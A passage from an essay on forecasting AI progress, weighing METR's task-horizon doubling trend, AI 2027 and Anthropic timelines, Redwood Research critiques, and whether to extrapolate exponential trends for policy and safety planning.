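| Growth in METR's horizon over nine months (seven-month doubling) | 2.4 times | About 6 times |
| Horizon on easy-to-verify programming, compared with METR's suite (Redwood) | 4 times | About 20 times |

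In this small collection, people were too optimistic about one well-known benchmark and too pessimistic about revenue and the length of programming tasks. A forecaster who followed only SWE-bench Verified in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the progress predicted in *AI 2027* was far too fast, while one who followed only revenue could reasonably have concluded that it was slightly too slow.

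Forecasts of transformative AI have moved back and forth. The AI Futures Project's expected dates moved later during 2025, but by April 2026 they had moved earlier again, by about a year and a half for both Kokotajlo and Lifland. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he was finishing his research for an explanation of why people's expected dates were getting later when everything changed. It is reasonable to revise a forecast often when there is new evidence, but if a few months of results can move it by more than a year, the next few months could easily move it back.

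Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. The post gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but said clearer definitions and intermediate predictions would have been better. Without those, the two sides could look at the same models in early 2027 and still disagree about who was right.

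### Whether to extend the line anyway

Extending a trend despite these problems can still be defended, because the alternative is somebody's judgement, which also has a poor record and, unlike a simple trend, can be adjusted to avoid an uncomfortable answer. Anyone who dismissed METR's seven-month doubling time as too fast in March 2025 would have made a worse forecast than someone who extended it, and even the extended trend would have underestimated progress. The Redwood researcher first expected progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025, and later expected it to be a good deal faster.

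Waiting to understand the trend before acting on it is also risky. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows about sevenfold in a year. If a government spent that year commissioning better measurements, the results would describe models that were already out of date. Since a new law can take two years, officials have to act on a guess about future systems, and if they don't make one explicitly, they are still assuming that nothing will change.

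Errors in the level of an exponential trend also have a limited effect on the forecast date. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares two definitions of an 80% horizon that give values about a factor of ten apart. With an extremely demanding required horizon of 125 years and faster-than-exponential growth, the two definitions gave dates of June 2030 and April 2031.

One argument against extending the trend is that it rests on little data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models' horizons in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. A company that happened to train on similar tasks could have made the trend steeper without improving its models much at anything else. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that the trend is visible over several years but finds the measurements too noisy to show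 one over months. For example, METR's uncertainty ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. METR's fastest rate, a doubling every 89 days, comes from the shortest of its three periods, so noise can distort it the most.

A more basic objection is that the successes all support the first claim, that the trend will continue. METR's trend did fairly well at predicting that horizons would keep growing, and the error in a revenue forecast can be measured. The second claim is about which score would make a catastrophe possible, and no forecaster has a record of predicting that correctly. Building such a record would take evidence from actual catastrophes, which nobody should want. A long run of accurate score forecasts can make the second claim seem better supported than it is.

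The first objection is much weaker for short extrapolations. Predictions based on METR's three growth rates differ by only 107 days for the next doubling. Over the nine doublings to a three-year horizon, they differ by more than two and a half years, and growth is more likely to have stopped being exponential by then. A company can therefore reasonably expect the horizon to double in the next three to seven months, and build harder tests and stronger safeguards before it does. Predicting the year in which a catastrophe becomes possible requires extending the trend much further, to a threshold that nobody has established.
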